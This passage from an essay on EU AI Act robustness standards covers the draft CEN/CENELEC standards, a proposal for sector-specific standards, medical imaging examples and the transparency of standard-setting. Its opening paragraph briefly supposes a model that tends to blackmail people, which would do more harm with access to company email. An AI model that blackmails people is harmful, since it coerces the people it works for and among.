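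Khlaaf argues that nobody can evaluate a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, and that safety work shouldn't have to wait for such an evaluation. That is a good reason not to demand a complete assessment of the model, but a provider can still test for a limited list of dangerous capabilities and common failures. The harm from some of those failures depends on the application. For example, a model that tends to blackmail people can do much more damage with access to a company's email than in a chatbot that can only answer questions about medicines.

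The two kinds of assessment therefore test different things, and the law already requires both in some cases. Nolte and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model inside a high-risk system is subject to both sets of rules. The provider is best placed to check the training data for leaked questions, test the model's resistance to attacks and look for misconduct in unfamiliar situations. The company that builds the product knows its users and can decide which errors are tolerable.

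The provider's scores can't replace the company's own tests, because results vary between tasks. In the Princeton experiments, for example, newer models were better than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but not on the general ones. A pharmacy could reasonably reject a model that did badly on both, but good results on both would be little evidence that the model handles kidney disease well.

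The pharmacy also has to test the model its customers will use. According to the International Network, different services can run the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers with fewer digits or limits how much text the model can read at once. The pharmacy should record the service, version and settings it tested, and repeat the test when any of them changes. If the service can replace the model without notice, the pharmacy needs to run a small set of questions every day to detect the change.

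## The proposal for European standards specific to use, data and model

Providers of high-risk systems must choose their own tests and thresholds, as the pharmacy in the last example had to, until a harmonised standard on robustness exists. The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write one. Tamponi and colleagues expect a standard for all sectors to leave too many of these choices to the provider, and they propose adding more specific standards.

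### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced that request two years later with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request lists ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where applicable, the standards must include objectively verifiable criteria and testing procedures.

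The standards may also include specifications for particular sectors, but they must cover a range of technical options from which a manufacturer can choose based on its system's purpose. They "shall also possibly include" guidance for making that choice, wording that leaves unclear whether CEN and CENELEC have to provide any.

The request sets stricter requirements for accuracy than for robustness. Standards on accuracy must, where justified, establish metrics and tools specific to certain systems. The two sentences on robustness require only that the specifications cover everything in Article 15(4). A single robustness standard with a menu of options for all sectors could therefore satisfy the request. Tamponi and colleagues take the Commission to mean that standards should provide sector specifications where relevant, but the June 2025 text uses only "may" for such specifications.

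The new request differs from the old one mainly in its legal footing and timetable. The Commission kept the scope and technical content, but aligned the wording with the final Act and made clear that it wanted harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC must now report every three months. The deadline moved from 30 April to 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

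### The draft robustness standard

Robustness was originally one part of a much larger document, the AI Trustworthiness Framework, which was meant to cover five of the ten subjects: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In November 2024, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI circulated a working draft to national experts, who had four weeks to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).

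The committee then split the draft in two. Part 2, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness ("prEN" marks a European standard still in preparation). DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 2's planned content as high-level requirements for all sectors and "a method to contextualize" them for particular domains or applications. This method could have addressed part of the criticism from Tamponi and colleagues, depending on how much it prescribed. Comments on the joint draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the Serbian standards body ISS.

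Later in 2026 the committee split the framework again. Part 1 now covers only logging, accuracy has moved to Part 4, and robustness to Part 5 (prEN 18229-5). DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for Part 5 and lists neither a draft nor an expected publication date. DIN also lists a draft of Part 2, dated January 2027, that still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title. Its abstract describes transparency, so the title is probably left over from the earlier plan.

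According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027 whether or not the standard is ready. That gives the committee 16 months from the start of Part 5. The part on logging went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. This was 18 months after the first working draft. Part 5 may go faster because the committee can reuse text from the joint draft. However, anyone can comment during the enquiry through a national standards body, and the committee must deal with those comments afterwards. The Commission must then assess the result and cite it in the Official Journal. It will also have to extend its request if it wants the work to continue under that request after February.

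The Act now has one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has cited it. If a provider follows the standard, its management system is presumed to comply with Article 17, but this presumption does not extend to robustness.

### The case for a few general standards

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, argues for a small number of standards that contain the core requirements for all sectors. These could refer to other documents for detail on particular types of system, such as those that process images or language.

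One of the JRC's reasons is that the Act's requirements affect each other. For example, a measure against attacks can lower accuracy, and a provider can handle such trade-offs more easily if the standards fit together. Another reason is that general requirements apply to every high-risk system, including new kinds that have no specific standard. The JRC notes that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. It also warns that too many requirements would be counterproductive, particularly if they are abstract.

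Tamponi and colleagues concede that general standards are efficient to develop and maintain. If researchers discover a flaw in a common method of measuring robustness, a committee can correct one document instead of twenty. With separate standards, sectors might also use the same word for different things or require incompatible tests. Tamponi and colleagues answer that this would not happen if the sector standards were built on the general ones.

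The JRC thinks it may be impossible for a standard to list every robustness technique or prescribe a measurement for every system. The standard should instead specify how to select measures and under what conditions to test. The JRC also wants requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues think a standard can hardly be both this general and this clear.

Precision and generality conflict less than they seem to. For example, a rule could require providers to test separately every condition named in their instructions for use, and to report the worst result with a confidence interval. An auditor could check compliance, and the rule would apply equally to a hiring tool and a heart monitor. But a company new to pathology would not learn from it that stains differ between laboratories, and a company that left stains out of its instructions would not have to test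 them.

### Kidney cancer and tuberculosis

Tamponi and colleagues support their argument with two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers attacked images of tissue. In the other, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested how well it recognised tuberculosis in American images.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
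|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Type of model | Convolutional network | Convolutional network |
| Change tested | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | Distribution shift from Chinese to American images |
| Measure | AUC before and after, and the share of attacks that succeeded | AUC before and after |

The systems have similar descriptions, yet the two teams tested them in completely different ways. Tamponi and colleagues attribute such differences to the use, the data and the model. The use determines what can go wrong and how much harm it does. The data determine what form a perturbation takes, such as blur in a picture or a typing error in a text. Scarce data can also restrict the choice of model, since neural networks usually need more examples than decision trees. The model also has its own weaknesses. For instance, batch normalisation, a common step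 that rescales the numbers inside a network during training, can raise accuracy but make some networks easier to attack.

The comparison is weak evidence for a general claim because it reflects what two research teams chose to investigate, which is not necessarily what each system should be tested for. A kidney cancer classifier may also be used in new hospitals and with new scanners, and the kidney team itself trained on American slides and tested on German ones. Someone could equally well attack the X-ray classifier. A hospital that bought either product would want to know about both problems.

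The tuberculosis test also changed both the patients and the definition of a positive case. The Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American images showed features associated with it and came from a collection that included other lung abnormalities. As with the two definitions of sepsis, this difference could account for part of any fall in AUC.

The claim is still plausible, because there is better evidence for it than these two papers. Swapped electrodes matter for heart traces and fog matters for cars, so no general list of perturbations would be much use to the makers of both. But the comparison raises a problem for the proposal, because if two image classifiers in the same branch of medicine need different tests, a standard for all of healthcare would also be too general.

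### The proposed system

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping the general standards and adding several layers. The last column of the table shows how each layer would apply to a hypothetical chest X-ray product.

| Part | Purpose | Possible content for a chest X-ray product |
|---|---|---|
| General standards | Shared terms and principles | Set thresholds before testing |
| Sector standards | Risks and requirements in one field | Test at hospitals that supplied no training data |
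| List of perturbations | Likely changes by use, data and model, with causes and remedies | Portable X-ray machines, patients lying down, faint deliberate noise |
| Repository | Current methods, their limits and providers' experience | A new way to simulate older machines |
| Benchmarks | Comparable tests | A shared set of X-rays from several countries |
| Sandboxes | Supervised trials in nearly real conditions | A trial in two hospitals before sale |

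The repository is the most original part of the proposal. Standards take years to change, but benchmarks can become obsolete within months, so providers could use the repository to propose methods and describe what has worked for them. The standards bodies would use these contributions to decide which standards to update. Until then, the contributions would be for information only. Tamponi and colleagues would also like separate sandboxes for different fields, although the Act requires only general ones in each country.

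With this system, the imaginary company that was new to pathology would not have had to discover a known problem for itself. The list would include stain variation, the repository would describe ways to test it, and an auditor could ask why if the company left it out.

The legal effect is less certain. The JRC points out that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of compliance, so using a method from the repository would not by itself protect a provider. Under the Commission's request, drafters cannot claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if it merely refers to another standard that addresses it, and they should avoid chains of references. If a general standard required X-ray companies to follow a medical imaging standard, the Commission would have to assess and cite the imaging standard too before the companies could receive the presumption. Each new layer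 of standards would add to the work that has already delayed the first layer.

### Who would maintain it

Tamponi and colleagues propose that the European standards bodies run the repository. These bodies are struggling with their current work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports in *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the joint AI committee and 35 in development, including a report on how the standards for the Act relate to each other.

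Sector standards may also be delayed. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the board overseeing the work of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards. A sector standard for robustness might be exempt, since the request allows sector specifications, but it would compete for the same experts.

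Writing such standards could take years. In aviation, the committee behind ED-324 has taken more than seven years to reach a draft, even though it serves a single sector with a strong safety tradition.

The lists of perturbations would also need constant maintenance. A sector with five uses, four kinds of data and three types of model would have up to 60 combinations, each with its own perturbations, and a new type of model could add 20 more. Tamponi and colleagues call for an exhaustive list in each domain but accept that nobody can identify every risk. A shorter list of perturbations that have caused documented failures would be easier to keep up to date.

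Tamponi and colleagues suggest using the OECD's existing catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI as a starting point for the repository, although they describe it as out of date and not designed for particular contexts. The repository could become outdated too, because collecting methods is much easier than employing people to check them and remove the bad ones. Providers also have a reason to recommend tests that their own products pass, so somebody independent would have to try each proposed method before others relied on it.

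### Easy tests, small firms and products with several uses

A choice of approved methods gives a weak product more chances to pass. If such a product has a 20 percent chance of passing each of five tests, and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or about 67 percent. Results for the same product usually go together, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still be above 20 percent unless the five tests always agreed. The request makes a range of options compulsory, so this problem arises with or without a repository. Sector standards could reduce it by making a few tests mandatory. For other tests, providers could record their choice of method in advance, as they must already do with thresholds.

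Specific standards could help or burden small firms. A start-up with six employees would have more documents to read, and might need to buy several of them, but it would not have to hire a specialist to work out which perturbations matter. The JRC similarly expects precise requirements to reduce effort and uncertainty, especially for small and medium-sized companies. A sector standard that specified thousands of expensively labelled images would cancel this benefit, so those drafting it would have to consider the cost of the tests as well as their quality.

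Small organisations also find it hard to influence what a standard contains. In slides that CEN and CENELEC (2026) published from a January event, ETUC complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. National bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have an expert for each of the 34 countries. Each new sector committee would leave such organisations with fewer people for each one, and large companies could more easily dominate the smaller groups.

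Some products are used in more than one sector. A company might sell the same speech recogniser to hospitals, for taking notes, and to employers, as part of a tool that scores job interviews. A medical standard might allow a loss of two percentage points in a noisy room and an employment standard five. The company could assess each use separately, with its own recordings and threshold, as the Act's focus on intended purpose suggests. But much of the work would be the same, and unless the two standards described noise in the same way, the company would have to repeat the same experiment in a slightly different form. This is a good reason to write the general standard first.

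### Who writes the standards and who can read them

If a sector standard set fixed thresholds, a committee would decide how much harm is acceptable, instead of each provider. Its decision would affect everyone who uses such products, so it matters who sits on the committee and whether outsiders can follow its reasoning.

In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, about how the AI standards were being made. According to a document published by the Ombudsman, the organisation argued that the work was heavily unbalanced and that the public had an overriding interest in knowing the affiliations of the experts involved. The organisation also cited a court ruling that treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

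The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The bodies are private, so the Commission cannot simply open their meetings, but it decides what to request from them and whether to accept the result.

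During the inquiry, the European Ombudsman also asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission issues itself. These could matter if the robustness standard is late or too vague. To write them, the Commission would need the technical expertise that the standards bodies lack.

Reading a standard is often expensive too. DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists even the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical robustness tests, at €76.70 or more. Ten documents at that price would cost €767, which is little for a company that pays a cardiologist to label thousands of heart traces, but a bigger obstacle for a patients' group or a student who wants to check whether a threshold makes sense. Tamponi and colleagues add that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because they can't freely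 read the official ones, so the paywall contributes to the confusion that standards are supposed to end.

EU law offers a way around this for some documents. In March 2024, the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission acknowledged in its 2025 request that people may ask for access to the standards the request covers. The ruling does not clearly cover an international standard like ISO/IEC 24029-3 unless it becomes a harmonised one. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, calls for easier public access to standards in general and for funding to help small firms, trade unions and civil society take part in writing them.
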